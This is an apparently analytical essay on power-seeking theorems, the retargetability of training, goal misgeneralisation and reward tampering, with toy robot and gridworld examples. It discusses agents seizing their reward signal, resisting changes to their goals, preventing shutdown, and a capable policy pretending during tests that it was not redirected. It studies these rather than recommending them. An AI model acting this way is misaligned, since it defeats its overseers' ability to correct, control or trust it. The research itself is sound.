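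In another gridworld, the features are the agent's two coordinates. It starts at (0, 0). Going left takes it to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The map looks balanced, with two squares on each side, and if each square had its own value, each side would be best in half of the arrangements. With weights on the coordinates, the results are quite different:

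| Weight on first coordinate | Weight on second coordinate | Best reward on the left | Best reward on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |

The first two rows form one orbit, where the agent goes right, and the last two form another, where it goes left. Swapping the weights never redirects the agent, because a swap can't turn a negative weight into a positive one. The theorem requires a majority in every orbit, so it doesn't apply in either direction.

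Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping two squares and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features first and then swapping the features' names. The condition holds for the shapes, since exchanging the triangle square with the star square has the same effect as exchanging the words "triangle" and "star". It fails for the coordinates, because no reordering of (−1, −1) gives (1, 1).

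Turner and colleagues let every state have its own reward, so their argument needed only symmetries in the environment. If a designer defines reward over features instead, we also have to check that the features preserve those symmetries.

### Objectives that nobody would choose

The counting theorem also requires the permuted parameters to be in Θ, the set of allowed parameters. The set of all utility functions over a finite list of outcomes is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging a function's utilities among the outcomes always gives another function in the set. The set of objectives that a designer might plausibly choose usually isn't closed. For example, a designer might reward Pac-Man for eating dots. Rearranging those rewards among all the possible screens would usually give a high reward to one screen and a low reward to an almost identical one, with no simple rule behind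 the difference.

The off/on example shows that restricting Θ can either create a majority or shrink one. Suppose we start with utility functions over sequences of actions, for which "off" and "on" are best equally often, and keep only those that don't depend on the commands sent while the agent is off. All four "off" sequences must then have the same value, say 9, while the "on" sequences might have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The swap that kept the two sides even would give the "off" sequences the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the resulting function depends on those commands, so it is not in Θ. The allowed functions are equivalent to utility functions over sequences of screens, and "on" is best in four fifths of the arrangements. If we restrict Θ further, to functions that add up rewards for states, the share falls to two thirds.

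The theorem can still apply if Θ is not fully closed, provided that the permutations that redirect the agent lead to other members of Θ. This makes the result sensitive to which objectives we consider plausible. Imagine that a designer would only ever give the agent one of these three tasks:

| Task | Blank screen | Room x | Room y | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 10 | 5 | On |
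| Saving power, with x as second choice | 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| Saving power, with y as second choice | 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |

If the only tasks are delivery and the first power-saving task, one permutation turns the power-saving task into delivery, and the agent is onefold retargetable from "off" to "on". Adding the second power-saving task removes this retargetability, because two allowed parameters then favour "off" and only one favours "on". The theorem would still apply if we added more delivery tasks instead.

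Turner thinks that the ways people specify objectives are flexible enough for the condition to hold in the situations that matter. His own examples only partly support this. In one, a designer trains an agent to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and rewards it at the end of the game with a weighted sum of the resources it holds. Turner expects that if any weight is positive, the agent will learn to gather that resource, and will have to survive to do so. If every weight is negative, it will learn to throw its resources away and will have no reason to avoid losing. Rearranging the weights does not change how many are positive, so either every weighting in an orbit gives the agent a reason to survive or none does, as in the gridworld with coordinates. To predict whether such an agent will try to survive, we need to know whether the designer would ever make all the weights negative, and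 we can't learn that by permuting them.

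## When the parameter is the reward used in training

The designer in the *StarCraft II* example gives her weights to the training process that produces the agent's policy, not to the agent itself. She could rearrange the weights before or after training, but rearranging them afterwards may have no effect.

Swapping the library's 10 with the kitchen's 5 after training had no effect on the delivery robot with two adjustable numbers. Suppose the designer instead swaps the values before training. Both of the robot's numbers start at 0, so the kitchen now has the effect on each update that the library would have had. If 90% of training runs would have produced a robot that usually goes to the library, 90% now produce one that usually goes to the kitchen. The designer can therefore use her table to redirect the training process, but not the finished robot.

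Turner and Tadepalli therefore apply the definition of retargetability to the training process, with the reward function as θ. The probability p(X | θ) then averages over two sources of variation. Runs with the same reward function can produce different policies, because training usually involves random starting values and random exploration, and one policy can lead to different outcomes on different days. For example, if seven runs in ten produce a robot that always goes to the library, and the other three produce one that tosses a coin between the kitchen and the dock, then p is 0.7 for the library and 0.15 for each of the other two.

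### From the reward function to the choice

We can write the whole process as a chain:

reward function → training → learned goal → choice

The chain is retargetable from A to B if a suitable permutation of the reward function redirects the final policies from A to B. The chain can fail to be retargetable even if its last step is. Suppose training always produces a robot that plans well and whose goal is to be at the dock, whatever the reward table. Editing the robot's learned goal could make it plan a route to the library instead, so its choices are retargetable through its goal. But rearranging the reward table before training would still produce robots that go to the dock.

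The learned goal does not have to match the reward function either. Training that reliably produced reward minimisers would be as retargetable as training that produced reward maximisers. A policy may not even have a meaningful learned goal, like the robot with two adjustable numbers. Retargetability depends on how the rewards used in training affect behaviour afterwards.

An invented example shows how strong this dependence has to be. Let A be the dock and B the library and the kitchen. With probability q, training gives the robot the reward table as its goal. Otherwise, it gives the robot a fixed goal of being at the dock. The robot plans perfectly in both cases. If the dock has the reward of 10, the robot always goes there. If another place has it, the robot goes to that place only if it learned the table, so it ends at the dock with probability 1 − q.

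| q | P(dock) if the dock has the 10 | P(dock) if another place has the 10 | Arrangements favouring the dock | Ties | Arrangements favouring the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If q is above 1/2, swapping the dock's value with either room's value redirects the training process, so the process is twofold retargetable from the dock to the rooms. If q is below 1/2, the dock is the more likely outcome under every table, so no permutation can change that. If q is exactly 1/2, the swaps produce only ties, so the process isn't retargetable, and the inequality in the counting theorem fails too.

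Most of the tables can favour staying on even when most of the robots choose to be switched off. With q at 0.6, four of the six tables favour the rooms. But if the designer trains equally many robots on each table, (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.4)/6 = 60% of the robots go to the dock. That share falls below half only when q is above 3/4.

If the fixed goal were instead to reach the library, and q were below 1/2, no table would favour the dock. The training process would then be retargetable from the dock to the rooms only in the trivial sense.

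### Learners that have to find the reward

The chain can also fail to be retargetable because the learner never discovers what the designer rewards. Turner and Tadepalli examine this in several learners, with arguments that range from proofs to guesses.

One proven result concerns a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among five actions, each with a fixed, immediate reward. The learner keeps an estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by trying another. After each trial, it replaces its estimate for that action with the reward it received. Training ends after 100 trials, and the policy then always takes the action with the highest estimate.

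The learner learns an action's reward from a single try, so it can miss the best action only by never trying it. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8% when ε is 0.1. The learner therefore usually settles on the action with the highest reward. The four swaps that redirect an agent choosing by immediate reward also redirect this learner, so it is fourfold retargetable from any one action to the other four.

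Turner and Tadepalli allow any initial estimates and don't specify ε, but the proof needs the learner to explore enough. For instance, let the five rewards be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and let the learner start with an estimate of 0 for "down" and −100 for everything else. It nearly always tries "down" first, and then keeps choosing it until it happens to explore something better. With ε at 0.01, the probability that the final policy chooses "down" is:

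| Reward for "down" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P("down") | 99% | 77% | 60% | 47% | 37% |

"Down" is more likely than the other four actions combined in three fifths of the arrangements, so this learner isn't retargetable away from it. With ε at 0.1 and the same initial estimates, "down" is more likely than the others combined only when its reward is 5, and the published result holds.

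A more extreme case is the deep Q-network (DQN), a learning algorithm for Atari games that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. Turner and Tadepalli consider training it on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward for each item the agent holds at the end. They argue that no choice of item rewards could get DQN to leave the first room. They inferred this from a published score of zero, not from an experiment of their own. An agent that scores zero has never picked up the first key, which it needs to leave the room. It therefore never receives an item reward, whatever values the designer assigns to keys, swords, torches and amulets, so every choice of values results in the same training.

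Like the rule that always chose death, DQN favours staying in the room under every θ. This conclusion depends on Θ containing only rewards for items. A designer who also rewarded steps towards the key would at least change the rewards DQN receives, and might lead it to leave.

Turner and Tadepalli next argue semi-formally about a learner that can explore three more rooms, where it can find a sword. Suppose the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, and the agent can finish with only one of them. It takes the key and stays in the first room. If the designer swaps the two values before training, the agent learns to leave and fetch the sword.

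Their version does not restrict the agent to one item. They list "a sword and a key" among the inventories the agent can finish with, and under positive weights both items together are worth more than the key alone. A learner that found the best inventory would then leave the room under every such weighting, so the swap would not change whether it leaves. The swap can have an effect only if the learner sometimes settles for a single item.

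They also have to exclude reward functions that give every item the same weight. Permuting equal weights changes nothing, so if an agent trained on even one of these functions stayed in the first room, no permutation could redirect it and the definition would not be met. They think this would happen in practice, because policies trained without any reward signal tend to stay where they start.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for an agent that maximises item rewards perfectly, leaving the first room is at least threefold favoured over staying, provided the weights are positive. Their claim about Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues that had recently solved the game, is much less secure. They say it is "probably" good at exploring even when rewards for items are rare, and so expect it to be more retargetable than a learner that reaches only four rooms, but they neither prove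 nor test this.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. If a designer gives a reward of 1 for the opening screen of *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0 for everything else, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If she rewards only the end of the game instead, a weak algorithm never finds the reward, but a strong enough one learns to finish the game. In 2022, they thought the same weakness explained why training agents was not yet dangerous, since agents could not learn the long sequences of actions they would need to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

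Competence is necessary for this kind of redirection but not sufficient. In the example with q, every robot planned perfectly, and the training process still wasn't retargetable when q was below 1/2. A better algorithm makes more outcomes reachable, but these examples don't show whether it also makes the learned goal follow the reward function more closely.

### A criterion for training processes

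Nobody can write down a formula for the policies that a large neural network will learn. Turner therefore looked for a condition that researchers could check without one. The set of allowed reward functions must be closed under permutation, and B must contain n copies of A. For every allowed θ and each permutation φᵢ that produces a copy, training must satisfy

p(A | θ) ≤ p(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·θ)

Here φᵢ·A is the copy of A inside B, and φᵢ·θ is the reward function after the same swap. The inequality requires trained policies to reach the copy after the swap at least as often as they reached A before it. If the inequality always holds, the reward functions for which training makes B more likely than A outnumber those for which it makes A more likely than B by a factor of at least n.

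For rules that depend only on expected utility, the two sides are always equal. The criterion is weaker, because it allows training to favour B's outcomes beyond what the rewards require, though not the opposite bias. Turner worked through a case with three actions, where one gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. All the initial estimates are low and the learner explores for 100 trials. With ε at 0.1, it settles on the rewarded action about 99.6% of the time and on each of the others about 0.2% of the time. These figures are the same whichever action has the reward, so the criterion holds with equality.

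In another of his examples, there are a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split equally between candy and a hug. A learner that tries actions at random finds the reward almost at once if only candy is rewarded, but if only chocolate is rewarded, it has about a two-in-a-million chance of finding the reward in a million tries. Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate therefore doesn't swap what the learner does, so the criterion fails. A planner with a map of the environment could get chocolate as easily as candy.

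With unlimited time, the learner would find the chocolate. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure has a majority for B in the long run, then under mild conditions it already has that majority after some finite time. With a trillion actions, that time might be very long. Ties are also a difficulty, because a process that ends up equally likely to choose A and B could favour A at every step along the way.

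Turner suggests testing the criterion in simulated environments. A researcher could keep the network, the environment and the training procedure the same, rearrange the rewards, train many policies on each arrangement and count how many reach each outcome. A varied sample of reward functions would show how easily training can be redirected, though no one could try them all. If reasonable changes of reward don't redirect training, any tendency to seek power in the trained policies must have a cause other than retargetability.

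As one such test, Turner proposes rewarding agents in the game *Minecraft* for ending up in a particular part of the map. Weak learners should wander near the starting point wherever the reward is. Under most reward functions, stronger learners should prepare for a long journey, perhaps by taming a horse or travelling through the Nether, where one step covers as much ground as eight steps elsewhere. The theorems don't strictly apply, because the agent sees only part of the world but its reward depends on its position in the whole world. The prediction that shared preparatory behaviour increases with competence is still useful.

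Turner worries that a sufficiently capable policy might pretend during such tests that training hadn't redirected it, to make deployment more likely. A researcher who counts only what policies do during the test would then underestimate how retargetable the training process is.

### Learned goals that differ from the reward function

In the footnote where they admit to using "reward function" loosely, Turner and Tadepalli also give a reason why a learned goal may differ from the reward. Reward changes the network and so affects how the agent behaves in new situations, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward there. (Krakovna and Kramar later proved a theorem about trained agents in new situations.) Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever functions the agent learns to optimise internally.

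Turner and Tadepalli therefore need a further assumption to extend their results to advanced agents, and they label it as speculation. A highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and they expect different reward functions to give it different goals. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change their priorities. If they are right, advanced training would produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions.

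Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show how much a learned goal can differ from the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in a new environment. It may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which is goal misgeneralisation. The paper adds that the usual remedies for incompetence can make goal misgeneralisation worse. For example, if a planner has a biased model of what is rewarding, a more accurate model of its environment helps it pursue the wrong goal.

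Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on Procgen, a collection of games that automatically generates new levels to encourage robust behaviour, and then changed the games slightly. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

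Shah and colleagues reported another case in 2022. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept losing reward.

Both agents had learned to pursue something that correlated with reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) attributes goal misgeneralization to training environments that either aren't varied enough or contain a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can reduce the problem, because it lets the agent distinguish the reward from its proxies.

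If two reward functions give the same rewards in every situation that arises during training, the difference between them can't affect what the agent learns, so permuting the rewards can't redirect a policy through that difference. DQN, for example, received zeros under every set of item rewards. Similarly, in CoinRun, rewarding agents for reaching the coin and rewarding them for reaching the far end of the level would have given nearly the same numbers, so switching from one to the other would hardly have changed the agents.

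But these experiments don't show that training is hard to retarget, because Langosco and colleagues changed the environment after training, whereas retargetability concerns what happens when someone changes the reward before training. If they had rewarded CoinRun agents for reaching the left end of the level, the agents would presumably have learned to run left, so the learned goal would have changed with the reward even if it never matched it exactly. In the example with q, the robots that didn't learn the table all had the same fixed goal. Misgeneralisation can produce a fixed goal like that, but it can also produce a different wrong goal for each reward function.

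The learned goal depends on other parts of training too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training to maximise expected return with training to minimise the largest expected regret. Regret is the gap between the best return available in an environment and the return the policy gets there. In an invented example, a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the library and 0 otherwise. The library is on the left in 99 of every 100 training buildings and on the right in the other one. A robot that always turns left has an average return of 9.9, while one that looks for the library gets 10. Training that only roughly maximises the average may therefore produce a robot that always turns left. But that robot has a regret of 10 in the unusual building, so training to minimise the largest regret creates strong pressure to correct its behaviour.

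The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected value, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its experiments on small grid worlds, the standard method of training on randomly varied environments produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policies required by the theory. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of the reward function therefore has to keep the training objective and the choice of environments fixed.

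### Experiments that change the reward

Some experiments from 2026 vary the reward and measure what the resulting policies do or say. These measurements are evidence about the policies' learned goals but don't establish what those goals are.

*PoEM* (2026) comes close to the kind of test Turner had in mind, because it keeps the training prompts fixed and changes only the reward. It predicts what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards. Training on different rewards changed the networks' weights in nearly unrelated directions, but the policies' behaviour varied along fewer directions than the rewards did. Combining a few trained policies could therefore predict much of what training on another reward would do, provided the new reward pushed behaviour in a direction those policies already covered.

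This matters for arguments that count reward functions, because if many rewards push behaviour in the same few directions, a large set of reward functions may produce far fewer distinct policies. Training could still be retargetable between two sets of outcomes, but the number of possible rewards would not reliably indicate how varied the resulting agents are. *PoEM* also suggests previewing a reward's side effects before training on it, which could make it easier to search for rewards that redirect a policy.

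Rewards can also affect answers that they weren't meant to change. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes training a language model on two signals at once. In one run, a reward model favoured the high end of indulgence versus restraint (IVR), a scale used in research on cultural values, while a second signal rewarded the language model for matching a target distribution of stances on another such scale, individualism (IDV). The share of neutral answers on IDV fell from 24% to 14%, as the target required. But many questions about IDV also bear on IVR, and the reward model pushed the answers to those questions towards the high end of IVR throughout training. The two objectives partly conflicted, and the improvement on IDV was smaller than on the corresponding scale in the other run.

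In the delivery robots' table, the designer can swap the values of the library and the dock without changing the kitchen's. But rewarding a language model for one kind of answer also affects its other answers, so a researcher who swapped the rewards for two kinds of answer could not assume that training would simply swap how often the model gives them.

Changing the reward can even change the procedure a policy uses to make decisions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares trained transformers with four known decision procedures. One of them, Bayes DP, plans over all the remaining steps and takes into account what it will learn along the way. Another, knowledge gradient (KG), maximizes the expected improvement from the next step alone. Policies trained on a reward for the final outcome behaved most like Bayes DP, and those trained on a reward for each step behaved most like KG.

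The experimenters could also move gradually from one to the other by giving each step more credit for what happened later. As they did so, the ordering of actions under the training objective changed from KG's to Bayes DP's, and the trained policies changed with it. This is good evidence that training can respond systematically to a change in reward, at least in these tasks. It also complicates the chain from reward function to choice, because the reward changed how far ahead the policy planned as well as what it planned for.

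## Agents whose goal is the reward signal itself

Training might produce an agent whose goal is to receive reward. The delivery robot that went to the kitchen when a faulty display there showed 20 had this goal. A more capable robot with the same goal would not have to wait for a fault. It could tamper with the reward, which means interfering with the process that produces the signal so that the signal stays high whatever the robot does.

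### A fourth outcome

In an invented example, the robots can also end the day by seizing the reward signal, which then reads 20. The designer's table still assigns 10, 5 and 0 to the library, kitchen and dock in some order, but she can't control what a seized signal reads.

We can compare two robots that plan perfectly. The signal robot's utility is the number it receives, so its θ is the designer's table. The outcome robot's θ is a utility function that assigns 20, 10, 5 and 0 to the four outcomes in some order. For the outcome robot, seizing the signal is just another possible event, which may be worth a lot or nothing.

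| | Signal robot | Outcome robot |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrangements of θ | 6 | 24 |
| Arrangements in which it seizes the signal | 6 | 6 |
| Arrangements in which it goes to the library | 0 | 6 |
| Arrangements in which it goes to the kitchen | 0 | 6 |
| Arrangements in which it goes to the dock | 0 | 6 |

The outcome robot seizes the signal in a quarter of the arrangements. It is threefold retargetable from seizing to the three places, because we can swap the value of seizing with the value of any of them. The signal robot seizes the signal under every table, so the designer can no longer use her table to send it to one place instead of another. It counts as retargetable from the three places to seizing, but only trivially, because no table makes it favour the places.

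The result changes if we permute the signal robot's total utilities, as it did for the agent with a bonus for death. When the table's values are 10, 5 and 0, the total utilities are 20, 10, 5 and 0, one of the outcome robot's 24 arrangements. Someone could therefore redirect the signal robot by editing its goal, but not by editing only the table.

Now suppose that seizing the signal is impossible and that both robots have the same values for the three places. Both go wherever the 10 is in all six arrangements. A researcher who rearranged the table in this building could steer the signal robot every time, but would learn nothing about what it would do if it could seize the signal.

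The signal robot's behaviour also depends on its chance of success and the size of the rewards. If an attempt to seize the signal succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot with 0, its expected reward is 20q, so the robot tries only if q is above 1/2. The designer could also make the library more rewarding than a seized signal by raising its reward to 30. But if a seized signal shows the highest number the equipment can transmit, the library's reward can at most equal it.

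### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this problem for idealised agents modelled on AIXI. They asked which of four agents would use a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it.

Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. With the box, it can receive 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and let r be its expected reward per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if we generously assume full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

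P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent has to be more than two thirds sure that the box exists if r is 0.5, and about 91% sure if r is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

Two of the other agents also use the box, although neither receives a reward. One wants to reach a goal, but its utility function checks only its observations, so it can use the box to produce the observations that count as success. The other wants to predict its observations correctly, and can use the box to make them predictable. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau call most of their reasoning "arguments" instead of proofs.

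The same problem can therefore arise whenever an agent's utility depends on observations it can control, even if those observations aren't rewards. In the off/on example, the majority for staying on was largest when θ assigned values to sequences of screens. If that agent could write to its own screen, it could see any sequence from either room. Permuting θ would then change what appeared on the screen, but not necessarily where the agent went.

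Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to read and rewrite the agent's program. They considered a special case in which the only possible replacement is a simple program that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The original agent can use the box to get full reward at every step unless its program is replaced. They argue that this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program.

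The premise of this argument is that an agent's goal is to receive reward, and the conclusion is that the agent would protect itself. If training reliably produced such agents, we wouldn't need retargetability, or a count of the reward functions that favour survival, to predict that they would try to survive.

### Utility over a model of the world

Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion about designed agents in 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises his argument that reinforcement-learning agents will alter their environments to get reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. Hibbard proposed that an agent should infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of that model. He compared this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and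 he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they are.

In his first example, an agent has to match a hidden true-or-false variable, which always takes the value that a visible variable had one step earlier. The visible variable follows a fixed pattern but has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that watches the visible variable can match the hidden one. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it will miss the breaks and guess less accurately. Its utility depends on matching the variable in its model, not on what it sees, so it leaves its observations alone.

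This works because the agent needs information. Hibbard notes that if nothing in the environment happened by chance, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations, so it would have no reason to protect its senses or to deceive itself. The designer also has to describe what she values before the agent has learned its model, and the agent then has to match that description to something in the model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" could fail to match anything. Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general.

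Agents can also keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes agents that use rewards to learn a "true utility function". Such an agent starts with a prior probability C(u) for each candidate utility function u. After receiving reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate for which u(s) is not r, and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

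Suppose one of our robots considers two candidate utility functions equally likely. The first assigns 10 to the library and 5 to the kitchen, and the second does the reverse. The robot visits the library and receives a reward of 10, so it rules out the second. It now goes to the library because the library is worth 10, and a bigger number on the display would not make the library worth more. But the robot has to know which readings to trust. If it seized the signal and applied the same rule to a reading of 20, it would conclude that its current state was worth 20. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* therefore distinguishes the observed reward, which may be false, from an "inner" reward that is better evidence about the true utility function.

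Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering with the reward function itself and tampering with the information it receives. In our building, the first would mean changing the table, and the second would mean giving the system that looks up the reward a false location for the robot. They ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to do either, meaning that tampering would help it get what it is designed to maximise.

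For the first kind, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend "current-RF optimization", in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. Suppose a robot could change its reward table so that the dock gave a reward of 20. A planner that maximises the reward it will receive makes the change and goes to the dock. A planner that uses the current table scores that future at 0, because the dock's current reward is 0, and goes to the library instead.

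The same calculation can make the second planner resist its designer. Suppose she plans to swap the library's score of 10 with the kitchen's 5 tomorrow. The planner foresees that it will then go to the kitchen, which today's table scores at only 5. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to prevent the swap. This is Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their utility functions from modification. A remedy for tampering can therefore make an agent harder to retarget, unless the designer also makes it ignore future changes to the table.

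Using the current table does not prevent the second kind of tampering either. If the system wrongly records that the robot is in the library, that table still gives a reward of 10. Hibbard's approach addresses this by basing the score on the robot's best estimate of where it really is. Everitt and colleagues conclude that their design principles together can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

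### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumptions

The agents in this literature want reward by definition. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked how an advanced agent would work out what its reward depends on. Cohen explained their argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In the "distal" model, reward is the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model it is the number that the camera sees. So far the two numbers have always been the same, so the agent's experience fits both models equally well. Cohen lists five assumptions that lead from here to disaster:

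1. The agent can come up with hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. It is possible for the agent to take lasting control of its reward.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent will make the two numbers differ and see which one it receives. It will receive the number the camera records, so it will reject the distal model and start to maximise that number.

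A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%. It normally receives 0.6 per step, and could receive 1 if the proximal model is true. To run a test, it gives up one step's reward, 0.6. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4. With five steps left, it is 0.016. The expected gain exceeds the 0.6 given up only if more than 151 steps remain. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would therefore not run the test, and making agents short-sighted is one of the remedies Cohen discusses. He has also designed an agent that deliberately violates the second assumption.

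Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model in which a computer on planet Earth evaluates a simulated game. It is more likely to hold for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

An interviewer suggested showing the agent cases where the box and the camera disagree, and telling it that the camera's number is not the real reward. Cohen replied that the agent could revise the proximal model to say that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has signalled an error. The revised model is slightly more complicated but still fits the evidence. He thought that repeated corrections might eventually make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and wanted researchers to look into this.

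With the fifth assumption, the fault becomes catastrophic. An interviewer objected that it would be much easier for an agent to alter itself than to take over the world. Cohen answered that an agent that only altered itself would expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would lose nearly all of its future reward. To keep receiving reward, it would have to prevent people from interfering. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent could always use more energy to make interference less likely, and would eventually compete with people for the energy they need to grow food.

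Like Ring and Orseau's survival result, this conclusion holds whatever the box was supposed to measure. But it assumes that the agent tries to maximise the number it receives. An agent that had learned to improve the world, rather than to maximise the number, could discover that the proximal model was correct and still behave as before.

### Whether training produces reward optimisers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that trained agents probably won't have reward as their goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but doubts that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

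His main argument returns to the example of the robot that puts trash in a bin and the person who presses a button to reward it. The resulting updates would strengthen the pursuit of reward only if the robot was already acting on thoughts about reward. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will realise that pressing the button would make it more likely to do so again. But nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want this.

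A capable robot that wants trash put away even has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it could make the robot care about the button instead and leave the trash where it was. Turner points out that this reasoning applies to most goals an agent might learn. Like Omohundro's, this is an instrumental convergence argument, but here the agent is protecting its goal from being changed by its own reward.

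Turner claimed that reward would not be trained agents' main goal, but he expected them to value it to some extent, since people do. He guessed that most people, if they had to choose, would take pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so he expected training to favour reward-seeking over time. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that the two policies might do equally well early on, when reward and task completion go together, so training might produce an agent that wants to complete the task. If that agent became capable enough to understand its situation, it might avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward instead.

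Lukas Finnveden doubted that reward would ever match the intended task so closely. When people rate an agent's work, for example, the agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like. But these small advantages may not accumulate before the agent's goal becomes fixed, just as a slightly higher average return did not guarantee that training would produce a robot that looked for the library instead of one that always turned left.

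### Policies that track reward while they run

Critics have replied that many important systems do not use the model-free policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay addresses. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go, searches through future moves and scores positions with a neural network trained on the results of earlier games. The critics say that deeper search corrects the network's mistakes, so the program does play to win. Such Go programs will give up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning, not on the margin. Turner has answered that most of the optimisation comes from the learned scores rather than from a search on reward itself, so the system may be aiming at something that was only correlated with winning.

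Even if the critics are right about AlphaZero, it is a planner and not an agent whose goal is the reward signal. It applies the rules of the game to positions in its own search, so the moves it evaluates don't include interfering with the equipment that records the result.

A second reply is that a model-free method can train a network that behaves like a planner. Suppose we use REINFORCE to train two robots to choose between the library and the kitchen. Only one room gives a high reward on a given day, and the designer occasionally swaps the two rooms' rewards. The first robot has no memory, so once training stops it doesn't respond to a swap, like the robot with two adjustable numbers. The second has a memory and sees its past rewards, and to do well in training it has to learn to detect a swap. If we then freeze its network and swap the rewards, it goes to the wrong room a few times before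 switching to the other.

Suppose the good room gives a reward on 80% of trips and the bad one on 20%, and the chance that the designer has just swapped them is 1 in 1,000. An unrewarded trip is four times as likely after a swap as without one, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. The odds are 256 to 999 after four unrewarded trips in a row and 1,024 to 999 after five, so the robot should change rooms after the fifth. A network that has learned to do this can respond to a change in reward without further training.

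The designer can redirect this finished robot, whereas in the previous section she could redirect only the training process, through her table. Turner was therefore wrong if he meant that model-free training can never produce a policy that pursues whatever is currently rewarded. But we can't tell from this example whether the robot values the signal. It could want to receive high numbers, or it could use the numbers as evidence about which room is better, like the agent that was learning a true utility function. The robot would make the same choices either way until it could get a high number without visiting the good room. Turner's definition doesn't settle this either, because the robot has no task apart from collecting rewards.

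### Evidence from language models

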